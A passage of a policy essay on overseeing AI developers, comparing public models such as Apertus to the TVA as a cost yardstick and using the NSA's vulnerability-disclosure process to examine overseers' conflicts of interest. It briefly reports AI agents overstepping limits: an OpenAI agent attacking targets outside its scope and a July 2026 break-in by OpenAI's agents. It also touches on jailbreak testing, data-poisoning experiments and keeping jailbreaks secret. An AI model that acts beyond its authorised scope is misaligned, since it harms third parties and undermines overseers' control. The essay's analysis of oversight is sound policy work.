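| A | 6% | 8% | (8 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5% |
| B | 8% | 6% | (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4% |

Neither developer can raise its own allowance by exaggerating, but each can raise the other's. If both claimed 20%, each would get 20% without the public builder and 11% with it. The public figure carries less weight when there are more developers. If five developers all claimed 8%, each would get (4 × 8 + 2) ÷ 5, or 6.8%. A government that suspected collusion could ignore the developers' claims and allow everyone 2%, but it would have to be sure that the public model was comparable.

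It may not be, because both developers could be telling the truth. Suppose the safeguard is a classifier with 8 billion parameters that reads everything the main model reads and writes. The computing needed to run a model is proportional to the number of parameters it uses on each token, so the extra computing is roughly the classifier's 8 billion divided by the main model's number. That is 2% for a model like Llama 3.1 405B (8 ÷ 405), 6% for a model that uses 133 billion parameters on each token, and 8% for one that uses 100 billion.

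The government could correct for this if it knew how large the developers' models were. Most leading developers don't publish that, so even this simple comparison requires some access to company records (level 1).

The same reasoning applies when a regulator grants exemptions. If the law excuses developers from safeguards that cost too much, and the regulator judges this from each developer's own figures, a developer has a reason to keep the safeguard expensive. If the regulator uses other producers' costs instead, a developer that finds a cheaper method saves money without losing an exemption. But the regulator must then be willing to block a product when the company insists that it can't comply, which will be difficult for a government that also wants the company's investment.

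### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Shleifer's scheme compares regulated firms with one another, but half a century earlier the United States had tried comparing them with a public producer. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned corporation that built dams and sold electricity in a poor region of the South. According to American Heritage, its supporters described it as a "yardstick" for judging the true cost of power. If the TVA could cover its costs at a low price, a private company that charged much more would have to explain why.

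Private companies called the comparison unfair. Time's *UTILITIES*, an article about the TVA's first rates, describes the usual complaint that a government business pays no taxes or interest and sets nothing aside to replace worn-out equipment. The TVA tried to answer this complaint in advance, but the argument continued for decades. When the Economic Policy Institute assessed proposals to privatise the TVA, it expected private owners to charge more because they would have to pay federal taxes and earn a return for shareholders.

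Even the TVA's tax advantage is hard to measure. A defender of the TVA in American Heritage cited a 1974 study by the accounting firm Coopers and Lybrand, which concluded that, as a private utility, the TVA would have owed no federal income tax in the previous ten years. Private utilities received generous tax breaks, including credits for pollution equipment that the TVA could not claim.

Cheap capital can make a bigger difference. Suppose a power station costs $100 million. A public builder that borrows at 3% pays $3 million a year in interest, while a private company that has to offer its lenders and shareholders 8% pays $8 million. The public builder pays less without being more efficient, because lenders expect the government to back its debts, which leaves taxpayers carrying some of the risk.

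The dams caused a different problem because they also controlled floods and helped shipping. The TVA charged part of their cost to taxpayers for these benefits, and the size of that part affected how cheap its electricity looked. For a $100 million dam, raising electricity customers' share from 50% to 80% would increase what they owe from $50 million to $80 million, or by 60%. Accountants can defend many ways of dividing the cost because the same structure serves all three purposes.

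The TVA's prices could also leave out costs altogether. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Tennessee Valley Authority* (1995) that the TVA was $26 billion in debt and had invested $14 billion in nuclear assets that produced nothing and were not included in its electricity rates. Anyone who used those rates as a yardstick that year would have compared private companies with a producer whose customers had not yet paid for some of its worst investments.

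A public AI builder could mislead a regulator in all these ways. It may get free time on a national supercomputer, rely on doctoral students and share its data preparation with other research projects. Its costs are useful to a regulator only if it values these inputs at what a company would pay for them.

### Apertus and other public models

The Swiss model Apertus is probably the best-documented public model. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on about 15 trillion tokens. About 40% of the training text is in languages other than English.

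The larger model's 6 million GPU-hours would cost about $12 million at $2 each. The team estimates that a realistic run with delays would take 4,096 chips for 90 days, which would cost about $18 million at the same rate. Neither figure includes preparatory experiments or the salaries of the roughly 100 people that *Apertus* lists as contributors and advisers. Training used 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/74 of the compute for the frontier run described earlier.

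Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimates that the first version was already about two years behind the best American models when it came out, according to Swissinfo's *Das Schweizer KI-Modell Apertus nach einem Jahr*. This is one engineer's impression, but the 70-billion-parameter model also scored well below open-weight models of similar size in published tests of programming, mathematics and logic. UK AISI has made two estimates of how fast cyber abilities were doubling, every eight months and every 4.7 months. At those rates, a model two years behind could handle only cyber tasks roughly 8 to 34 times shorter than those the best models could handle.

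Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) reports that the team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. The new version comes in the same two sizes but adds image and audio input and reasons better. Lavrovsky (2026), who leads the Apertus community, says the larger model was trained on a total of 17 trillion tokens, which would raise its pretraining compute to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Artificialy says the new version has caught up a good deal with other open-weight models but still lags behind them as an agent.

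Apertus 2.0 was in training in October 2026 and should come out in early 2027, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, says it will be the largest model the team can train on its own infrastructure. That infrastructure is Alps, a supercomputer with 10,752 GH200 chips, the same type that Isambard-AI uses. Other scientists also need Alps, but if Apertus had all of it for a year and used 21% to 31% of its peak speed, it would get between 7 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a seventh to a fifth of the frontier run.

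Other publicly supported European models are smaller. EuroLLM, from a group of European universities and companies, has up to 22 billion parameters, and Spain's Salamandra, Italy's Minerva and Germany's Teuken each have a version with about 7 billion. None of these projects is close to building a frontier model, and Schlag says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

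### What a public model can show a regulator

Apertus gives regulators figures for assessing rules that developers may call impractical. Website owners can ask AI companies not to collect their pages by listing the companies' crawlers in a file called robots.txt. The Apertus team checked these files in January 2025 and removed the pages of owners who had opted out, including copies collected before the opt-out. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. Those figures give a developer little support for arguing that respecting opt-outs would leave it with too little text to train on.

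Losing 8% of the text could hurt performance disproportionately if the missing pages were unusually good. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, told Swissinfo that being truly open source probably means giving up some data and that this affects performance. The size of the effect on Apertus can't be measured because the team didn't train a second 70-billion-parameter model on the unfiltered text. But Dongyang Fan and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on Apertus, made the comparison with models of 1.5 billion parameters. Respecting opt-outs had almost no effect on general knowledge, but the models did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine without the big publishers' pages.

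The team also measured how many training tokens it takes to stop a model from reciting its training data, which matters for copyright and privacy. During training, the software ignored a small share of the tokens when it measured the model's error. The model never learned to predict those tokens, so it tends to make mistakes when repeating a long passage. This used up about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, or 2%. To test the method, the team planted passages from old books in the training data, each between one and 128 times. Even passages repeated 128 times were hard to extract word for word, and the model's scores on ordinary tasks did not suffer.

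An overseer could add its own experiments to a public training run in the same way. The team needs only one model, because the planted passages barely affect the rest of the training and those repeated once can be compared with those repeated 128 times. The Apertus team also planted synthetic examples for research on data poisoning. The larger Apertus model took more than 300 times as much compute as the largest model in the poisoning study described earlier. An overseer could therefore use a public model to run such experiments much closer to frontier scale for little extra money, though this doesn't work for changes that affect the whole model, such as a new filter.

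Public models can also show what level of safety is achievable. HarmBench, a standard test, measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, including some that use jailbreaks. In the Apertus team's tests, Llama 3.3 70B complied 39% of the time and the larger Apertus model 32%, but the similarly sized Qwen2.5-72B complied only 11% of the time and the much smaller EuroLLM-22B 8%. A developer whose model did as badly as Llama would find it hard to argue that a lower rate was technically out of reach. A low rate may also come from a model that refuses too many harmless requests, so a regulator would have to check for that as well. Public ownership doesn't make a model safe, since rates among the public models ranged from 6% for the smaller EuroLLM model to 45% for Teuken.

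Developers may also describe a duty to document their work as too expensive. The Apertus team published its code, data preparation scripts, intermediate checkpoints and test results. It also described what went wrong. For example, switching to 8-bit calculations made training about 26% faster, but after about 300 billion tokens the model's error rose sharply, and the team went back to 16 bits. That record would help an overseer judge a developer's explanation for a similar jump. The overseer could also practise Shavit's method for checking training transcripts on the Apertus checkpoints before asking a company for its own.

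Apertus shows that a team of this size can publish all this, but the team did not report how many working hours it took. A regulator that wants that figure would have to ask a public builder to record staff time from the start. Apertus also falls below the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, so it provides no evidence of how much work the extra duties above that threshold require.

For some safeguards, the regulator doesn't need a publicly built model. It could measure the running cost of a classifier on any large open-weight model (level 4). *Deep Ignorance* measured the cost of filtering dangerous biology out of training data using only small models (level 5). A model on the scale of Apertus is most useful for measuring costs that appear only when a team takes a large model from data collection to release.

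A public model weaker than those at the frontier can't reveal risks that appear only at the frontier, or the drawbacks of controlling them. Before releasing Apertus, its developers checked by hand for dangerous answers, including some about weapons, and found nothing that justified a delay. That check can't show whether a model that can break into company networks is safe to release. OpenAI has to restrain an agent that sometimes attacks targets outside its scope, and a public builder can't measure the drawbacks of such restraints on a model too weak to carry out the attack.

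### The case for a public option

Some advocates want far more than a yardstick. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal call for "public AI", in which the government would own and run computing, data and models, and would regulate private AI companies like public utilities. They argue that companies would offer the government better prices if they knew it could do the work itself. They also argue that staff who built public systems could judge more accurately what companies were selling, and that the government would depend less on contractors who might withdraw a service over a political disagreement.

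Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, have argued for public AI on more democratic grounds since 2023. They think a few companies shouldn't make all the important choices about how models work and whose writing goes into them. A public model would exist alongside commercial ones, and citizens could influence it through politics. Apertus is a modest example, since its team chose to respect opt-outs and to include languages with few speakers, which companies have little commercial reason to support.

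Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and used to work in government supercomputing, rejects most of the Vanderbilt paper's case. He doubts that a public competitor would lower prices, because AI developers already compete fiercely. Public competition suited electricity better, since a kilowatt-hour from the TVA was as good as one from a private company. Few suppliers would lower their prices because a government threatened to replace their frontier model with one two years older. Open-weight models, which anyone can download for free, already put more pressure on prices than a weaker public model could.

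In 2024 Lockwood also doubted that a big technology company would ever withhold a critical service over a political difference. That doubt looks less justified after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the American order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from two of the company's models. Blick reports Schlag as saying that Switzerland is developing its own AI because access to international AI isn't guaranteed. This is a good argument for having some model that nobody can switch off, but an open-weight model from another country would also meet that need, and the best of them are stronger than Apertus.

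The Vanderbilt paper also argues that the government needs its own frontier models for safety research, and that if a model develops dangerous abilities, publicly accountable officials in a secure facility should be the first to encounter them. Lockwood calls building models to rival the largest companies "not tractable, full stop", and thinks the companies guard their facilities at least as well as the state does. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 suggests he trusted the companies too much. But UK AISI also had an incident on the open internet that month, so a public laboratory would not necessarily have been safer.

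Lockwood's point about the difficulty of the engineering is stronger. He wrote that he would love to see one of the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, in a government laboratory, fully train a model with a trillion parameters. Alps is in the top ten, and the Apertus team completed a long training run on it after fixing a faulty chip driver, slow storage and a bug that crashed machines. But the model has only a fourteenth as many parameters as Lockwood asked for. The run shows that public bodies can train large models, but not that they can keep up with the frontier.

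He also asks what happens to public machines when Congress fails to pass a budget. Each idle week would waste about £1 million for a machine as expensive as Isambard-AI. A government could reduce this risk by funding the builder for several years at a time.

Apertus has also had trouble finding users, which matters more if it is meant to be a public option than if it is meant to be a yardstick. People have downloaded it more than four million times, and the Swiss canton of Ticino uses it to translate official documents. But Liip, a Zurich agency that tested it for a city information service, has not yet used it in a client's project. Lavrovsky concedes that the project's large share of public computing time is controversial. A regulator could learn what data filtering costs even if nobody used the model, but taxpayers would reasonably wonder why the government hadn't run a cheaper experiment.

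### Should the regulator build the yardstick?

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) shows what can happen when one body both produces and regulates. It sells electricity to local power companies and also has authority over what they charge their customers, according to Synapse Energy Economics' *Electricity Prices in the Tennessee Valley*. Synapse found that limited information about how the TVA set its own rates left many questions open. TVA Watch, a critic of the authority, told the Senate that no other body in the country had comparable power. The group defended the "fence", a limit Congress placed on the TVA's territory in 1959, arguing that without it the TVA could use its government privileges to win customers without being the most efficient supplier.

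An AI regulator that built its own model would have a similar conflict. It would want its safeguards to look cheap, because a low figure makes its rules easier to defend, and it could get one by leaving out free computing time or staff costs. It would also have to decide whether its own model met the rules. Even if its figures were honest, a developer could attack them in court as the work of a rival. (The larger danger, that such a body gives the state too much power over AI, is a separate problem.)

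Switzerland avoids this because the universities and the supercomputing centre that build Apertus don't regulate AI companies. But separate organisations can still answer to the same minister, as the Sovereign AI Unit and UK AISI do in Britain. If the minister had promoted a public model from the unit as a national success, officials at UK AISI might hesitate to report that a private developer's safeguards were better.

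A builder that is independent of the regulator has no particular reason to measure what the regulator needs. The Apertus team counted the text it lost to opt-outs because that interested its researchers, but it didn't count the hours spent on documentation. A regulator could solve this by paying the builder to keep such records and run agreed comparisons, with a state auditor checking the accounts.

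Publishing the method would help as much as separating the organisations. A developer that distrusts the 8% figure can run the Apertus team's filtering code itself, whereas outsiders had to guess how the TVA set its rates. If the regulator also announces in advance how it will turn the builder's figures into an allowance, it can't later change the formula to suit its own rule or punish a particular company.

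## The NSA as a precedent for overseers who can exploit what they find

A public body can have a conflict of interest without making a product. The US National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, breaks into foreign computers and communications to gather intelligence. It also protects the American government's most sensitive systems from foreign spies. For both jobs, it looks for flaws in software that other people wrote. If it finds one in Windows, it can tell Microsoft, which will repair the flaw for everyone, including the NSA's targets. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it, which leaves American hospitals and banks exposed to anybody else who finds it.

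An AI overseer could face the same choice even if it never trains a model, because its testers learn how to get models to do dangerous things, and other parts of their government may want those things done.

### Reporting a flaw or keeping it

The American government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. (An "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision.) It kept the process largely secret until November 2017, when the White House published the rules in *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. Inside Privacy attributes the publication partly to allegations that major cyberattacks had exploited flaws the government was withholding. The rules put the public's interest in cybersecurity first and let the government keep a flaw secret only if it has an overriding need to use it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

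The process has six steps.

1. An agency that learns of a flaw checks whether it is both newly discovered and not publicly known, the two conditions that *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws* gives for starting the process. The agency then sends the secretariat a description of the flaw, the products it affects, and a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
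2. Within one business day, the secretariat notifies the other agencies and asks which of them have a stake.
3. Those agencies have five business days to accept the recommendation or object. If one objects, it has seven more to look for a compromise with the agency that submitted the flaw.
4. If they can't agree, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can appeal to more senior officials through the National Security Council.
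5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the company within seven business days "when possible", according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017).
6. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year until the flaw becomes public or somebody fixes it.

Even if everyone meets these deadlines, a contested flaw can take about two months to reach the company, because the board normally meets once a month. Gizmodo reports that the process can move much faster when attackers are already using the flaw.

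The board's members come from the departments of Homeland Security, Energy, State, Treasury, Justice, Defense and Commerce, the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Most of these agencies don't hack foreign computers, so the ones that do can't easily outvote the rest. But the NSA runs the secretariat, which prepares the agendas, manages the flow of information and keeps the records, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). The NSA probably also finds many of the flaws the board discusses.

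Under the rules, the board must weigh four things. The first is defence, which includes how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely adversaries are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. Against that, the board weighs how useful the flaw is for spying, military operations or criminal investigations, and whether there is another way to get the same information. The third is the harm to the government's relations with companies if they learned that it had known about the flaw, and the fourth is the effect on relations with allies. The rules don't specify how much each should count, so two conscientious boards could reach opposite decisions about the same flaw.

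Some flaws never reach the board. The rules exclude badly configured systems and products with no security features. They also exempt flaws that government researchers already intend to disclose quickly. That exemption is harmless, but critics worry about the one for sensitive operations and agreements with partners. An agency keeps its own list of flaws exempted on those grounds and reports them to the board's chair, and the details are in a classified annex.

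### What the published figures leave out

The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it had reviewed internally in products made or used in the United States. The rest included flaws that companies had fixed before the NSA told them and flaws it kept for national security. The NSA didn't say how many flaws there were, how serious they were, or how long it had used any of them before telling the company. An agency that disclosed 91 of 100 flaws would report the same percentage whether the nine it kept were trivial or could open any Windows computer.

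The 2017 rules require an annual report on the number of flaws that agencies discover, keep and disclose, according to Threatpost. According to the first report to become public, in early 2025, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which had been through the process in an earlier year. The report didn't include the number of flaws the government kept, so outsiders can't calculate what share it disclosed.

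The process also has little protection, because it rests on a presidential policy. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) reports a warning from Andi Wilson of New America, a think tank, that the administration then in office or the next one could change it "with the stroke of a pen". Senators had introduced a bill to put the process into law, but Congress never passed it. Six months after publishing the rules, the White House abolished the post of the cybersecurity coordinator who ran the process, though the rules allowed for a successor.

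### A weakened standard

Encryption relies on random numbers, and anyone who can predict those numbers may be able to read the messages. In 2006 NIST, the American standards institute, approved several methods of generating them, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. The following year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain constants in Dual_EC_DRBG could have kept a secret that let them predict its output, but NIST left the method in the standard.

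In 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had deliberately weakened encryption standards. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and later withdrew it. The NSA has never publicly admitted to planting a backdoor, but its research director wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop the method after the 2007 warning was regrettable.

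NIST suffered more from this than the NSA did, because its standards are useful only if people trust them. The law required NIST to consult the NSA, and it had too few cryptographers of its own to challenge the advice it got. Outside experts who reviewed the affair in 2014 told NIST to hire more cryptographers and to be ready to reject the NSA's advice. CAISI is part of NIST, so its engineers are a safeguard against bad advice from other parts of the government as well as from AI companies.

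### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file-sharing software. Former officials told The Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a collection of NSA tools and began publishing them. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* names this leak as one reason for the calls to reform the process.

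Once the NSA knew it had lost the tool, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on each computer it reached and demanded payment. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. WannaCry spread to about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England.

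The patch was 59 days old by then and protected computers that had installed it from this method of attack, so the NSA's silence was not the only cause. But an earlier warning would have given hospitals years to install the patch instead of two months. It is not publicly known whether the NSA ever put the flaw through the equities process.

The NSA could also lose such a secret without a theft, because somebody else might find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, estimated in 2017 that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws each year. If a share r becomes known every year, the chance that a particular flaw is known after t years is

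1 − (1 − r)ᵗ,

which is 25% after five years at RAND's rate. If r rose to 20%, the chance would be 67%. (Rivals who find a flaw and keep it secret too don't show up in RAND's estimate.) AI will probably push the rate up. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from an American AI policy think tank, suggests that individual secret flaws may lose strategic value as more people independently discover them. That strengthens the case for reporting flaws.

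### One agency or two?

After the Snowden leaks, President Obama appointed a review group whose five members included a former acting director of the CIA. In December 2013 it proposed moving the NSA's defensive branch, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Defense Department. The group argued that people who have found a way into a system may not want anyone to block it. It also noted that attackers get their bosses' attention more easily than defenders, because a successful break-in produces intelligence that senior officials can read, while a successful defence produces nothing to show them. The group added that companies would find it easier to work with a defensive agency if it didn't belong to a spy agency.

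Obama did not adopt the proposal. In February 2016 the NSA announced nearly the opposite, a reorganisation that merged its spying and defensive directorates into a single operations directorate.

The argument for keeping attack and defence in one agency is that attackers make better defenders. Somebody who has spent years breaking into networks knows which defences intruders fear and which only look impressive. Spies also see foreign hackers' tools and plans before anyone else. In addition, a country may not have enough skilled people to staff two agencies. The review group itself accepted that experts learn from doing both kinds of work, and wanted the two agencies to keep exchanging knowledge.

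Some evidence suggests that a combined agency can defend well. In 2019 the NSA set up a Cybersecurity Directorate, which again gave defence its own leadership, and in January 2020 the agency publicly reported a serious Windows flaw that it could have exploited. But we can't tell from one well-publicised report what other flaws the agency had found.

Britain chose the combined model too. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises hospitals, companies and the public, opened in 2016 as part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. GCHQ published its own version of the equities process in 2018. Its starting presumption is that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest, and the official who chairs its decision-making board usually comes from the NCSC. That gives defenders a stronger position than they have in Washington, where the NSA runs the secretariat. Germany and France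 have cybersecurity agencies outside their spy services. It is hard to say which arrangement works best, because the flaws a country keeps are secret under all of them.

### UK AISI's links to GCHQ

UK AISI is not part of GCHQ, but the two have close links. GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, in 2023. In September 2025, according to Transformer, the government made a former chief AI officer of GCHQ the institute's interim director. The NCSC also helped review the Zero Energy cyber range. These links illustrate the argument for combining testing with intelligence work, since a testing body with about 100 technical staff can't easily find that much experience of real attacks elsewhere.

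Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (April 2026) reported that the NSA's British counterparts had said they had access to Mythos Preview through UK AISI. Axios didn't specify whether this meant GCHQ as a whole or only the NCSC, or what they did with the model. They may only have helped with AISI's tests or looked for vulnerabilities in British networks.

### What the NSA did with Mythos

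In the same report, Axios was the first to reveal, citing two sources, that the NSA itself was using Mythos Preview, even though the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had given the model to about 40 organisations and named only 12 of them. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026).

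Two days later, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American power companies, hospitals and other essential services defend themselves, did not have the model. If both reports were right, the NSA, which attacks as well as defends, got Mythos before CISA, which only defends. CISA had also lost more than a third of its workforce, which may partly explain the difference.

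Bloomberg then reported that the NSA was testing Mythos on Microsoft's software, a story summarised in *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026). The NSA compared the model with its other tools and liked its speed, but the officials who spoke to Bloomberg didn't say which flaws the model had found or whether the agency already knew about them. Any flaw that was new and secret should have gone through the equities process, unless an exemption applied. The exemption for partner agreements might conceivably cover an agreement with Anthropic, though nothing in the reports suggests that the NSA has used it this way. Microsoft also had Mythos, so it had a good chance of finding the same flaws.

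In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency. Later accounts differ in how much they claim. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* repeats that the offensive use is already happening. Tom's Hardware emphasises that the newspaper's sources expected the model to help the NSA get into networks in countries such as China or Iran. According to Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026), the sources were anonymous and the use of Mythos in offensive missions remains unconfirmed. The engineers' part in any operation is also unknown, and they may only have adapted the model and shown analysts how to use it.

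Senator Mark Warner made a much more widely reported claim at a Senate hearing on 11 June. He said that Anthropic's Mythos model had got into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours, and attributed this to the NSA's director. KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* carries a milder version, which an unnamed official later gave the Associated Press. The official said the model had identified certain flaws within hours during a joint exercise by Anthropic and the intelligence agencies, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. Another official told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood. The milder version is more plausible, and it describes the kind of defensive work that supporters of a combined agency have in mind.

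The NSA then lost part of its access because of the Commerce Department's order of 12 June. Even the country's best-equipped hacking agency depended on a model that another department could take away at short notice. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two unnamed people. One said that some NSA analysts learned a week after the order that they would lose Mythos, and the other said that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. The official who spoke to The Economist's editor said that the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own systems to find weaknesses, had lost the model too. The interruption may have been short, since the Commerce Department began to relax the order on 26 June.

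The New York Times has also reported on a longer-term contract, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The intelligence agencies didn't have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others on their classified networks, but Mythos also ran on older chips. The draft contract barred the model from processing Americans' data. It reportedly left out the phrase "any lawful use", which had derailed Anthropic's earlier talks with the Defense Department.

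### The NSA as an AI overseer

While the NSA was using Mythos, it also gained a formal role in judging such models. The executive order of 2 June, which set up the voluntary 30-day review, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking skills and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead this work, and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is one of those they consult, according to the American law firm Wilson Sonsini. NIST therefore has a smaller role in measuring dangerous AI skills than the NSA, whose advice once damaged NIST's encryption standards.

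Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), warns that secrecy gives the government some freedom to widen or narrow its reviews without telling anyone. The order also lets developers work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that get a covered model early. According to Mondaq, this effectively gives the government a say in who receives the model as well as whether it needs special treatment.

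In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not reveal which companies were taking part in the programme, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The civilian testing centre, CAISSI, has meanwhile moved closer to the security officials. In October the White House planned to move three senior CAISSI staff there to report to its science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. President Trump had just asked Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to also coordinate the government's AI policy. Clayton could therefore oversee both the safety tests and the intelligence agencies that want to use the models.

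There is a good case for involving the NSA in testing, because a civilian team may not know what a professional hacker would try next. IAPS, which wants more independent government testing, recommends joint evaluations that draw on the NSA, CISA and the Department of Energy. But the NSA can contribute its knowledge of hacking without also running the benchmark.

### What an AI overseer might want to keep

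The NSA's history suggests that an overseer can have a serious conflict of interest at level 3, long before it trains its own model. The conflict depends on whether the overseer's government wants to use what the testers find, and on how close the testers are to the people who would use it.

A flaw in an AI product is the closest match to EternalBlue. When the American testing centre found a way to take over the computers that ChatGPT Agent was using, it told OpenAI, which fixed the problem within a business day. If the NSA had found that flaw while officials in a foreign ministry were using the product, it would have lost a way into the ministry's computers by reporting it. The testing centre is part of the Commerce Department, which doesn't spy on foreign ministries, so its testers had nothing to gain by waiting.

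The equities process may not cover everything that AI testers find. The 2017 rules don't mention AI models. They clearly cover a flaw that lets an attacker take over a computer, but may not cover a jailbreak that only gets a chatbot to answer a forbidden question. A government that wanted to keep such a jailbreak secret, perhaps to use against a hostile army's model, could argue that it didn't have to consult anyone.

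AI tools could also overwhelm the process with ordinary software flaws. Anthropic says that Mythos has found thousands of serious ones, though Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that the true number is hard to judge because the company hasn't published how often the model raises false alarms. The government's process disclosed only 39 flaws in all of 2023. If an agency's model found 1,000 real flaws a month and the board met for eight hours to discuss them, it would have 29 seconds for each. The agencies could settle most cases among themselves or group similar flaws together, but then whoever wrote the rules for sorting the flaws would in practice make most of the decisions.

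Outsiders would struggle to notice if testers delayed a fix on purpose, because there are honest reasons for delay. According to IAPS, among flaws that were exploited, the average time between disclosure and the first confirmed attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. An overseer that publishes a flaw before the company has a patch ready can therefore do real harm. If three months pass before an announcement, the testers may have been waiting for the patch, or their colleagues may have been using the flaw.

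A government may also prefer to keep test results secret so that its targets don't prepare for an attack. The American testing centre stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026, the same month the order classified the NSA's benchmark. No public evidence connects either decision to a wish to use the models for hacking. Officials may have wanted to avoid helping attackers or embarrassing American companies. UK AISI published detailed results on Mythos despite its links to GCHQ, which is somewhat reassuring, though outsiders can't know what it left out.

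The NSA's dealings with Anthropic raise the further problem that an overseer may favour a supplier. If The New York Times is right, the NSA had no other quick way to run a current model on its classified networks. The agency also helps decide whether Anthropic's next model needs special treatment, and it might go easy on a company it depends on. Or it might exaggerate a model's danger, because a "covered" label would give the government a say in who else gets the model early, and the NSA would prefer that its targets not be among them. None of the reports claims that the NSA has done either, but a developer that lost a close decision would have good reason to wonder whether the agency's interests had affected it.

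### Where the comparison breaks down

Microsoft can fix a flaw in Windows without making Windows less useful, but Anthropic can't remove Mythos's hacking ability without making Mythos less useful, because a model uses much of the same skill to break into software as to write and repair it. The company can train the model to refuse, add classifiers or limit who may use it. The ability still remains in the weights, so when an overseer reports that a model can attack a company network, there is no patch that anyone could delay.

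The government also has less to gain from keeping an AI test result secret. When the NSA tells Microsoft about a flaw, it usually loses a tool, because the tool stops working against anyone who installs the patch. Publishing a test result doesn't make the model less useful. Mythos was just as useful to the NSA after UK AISI announced that the model could finish a simulated 32-step attack.

The developer usually already knows what an overseer finds. The NSA could hide the flaw that EternalBlue exploited from Microsoft for years, but Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of its hacking skills before UK AISI published anything. An overseer can still keep such a finding from hospitals, power companies and other governments, which need to know when to strengthen their defences. It may also learn things the developer doesn't know, especially if its testers are better at drawing out a model's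 abilities. A set of tools that made a model twice as good at hacking could be as useful to a spy agency as a secret software flaw.

A government that wants to hack with AI therefore needs continued access to a strong model with few safeguards, on terms it likes, more than it needs secrets about the model. An overseer already has some of that access. While the overseer tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for unusual use and switch the model off. The developer has much less control over a model that runs on a classified network.

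This matters for UK AISI because it still depends on companies' permission. OpenAI and Anthropic may not mind if the NCSC helps with the institute's tests, and may even welcome it. A French or Chinese developer that considered sending the institute an unreleased model would have to ask whether GCHQ would get to use it too.

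## How an overseer can turn into a state developer

An overseer could become a developer gradually, without anyone proposing that it should. It buys chips for testing, and other officials ask to use them when they are idle. Its engineers know how to train models and would like to train bigger ones. Ministers see that the machines and the people are already in place, and want a national model. Security agencies then want a version that nobody else can use. All of these pressures are plausible, but there is much more evidence for some than for others.

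### Idle chips and ambitious engineers

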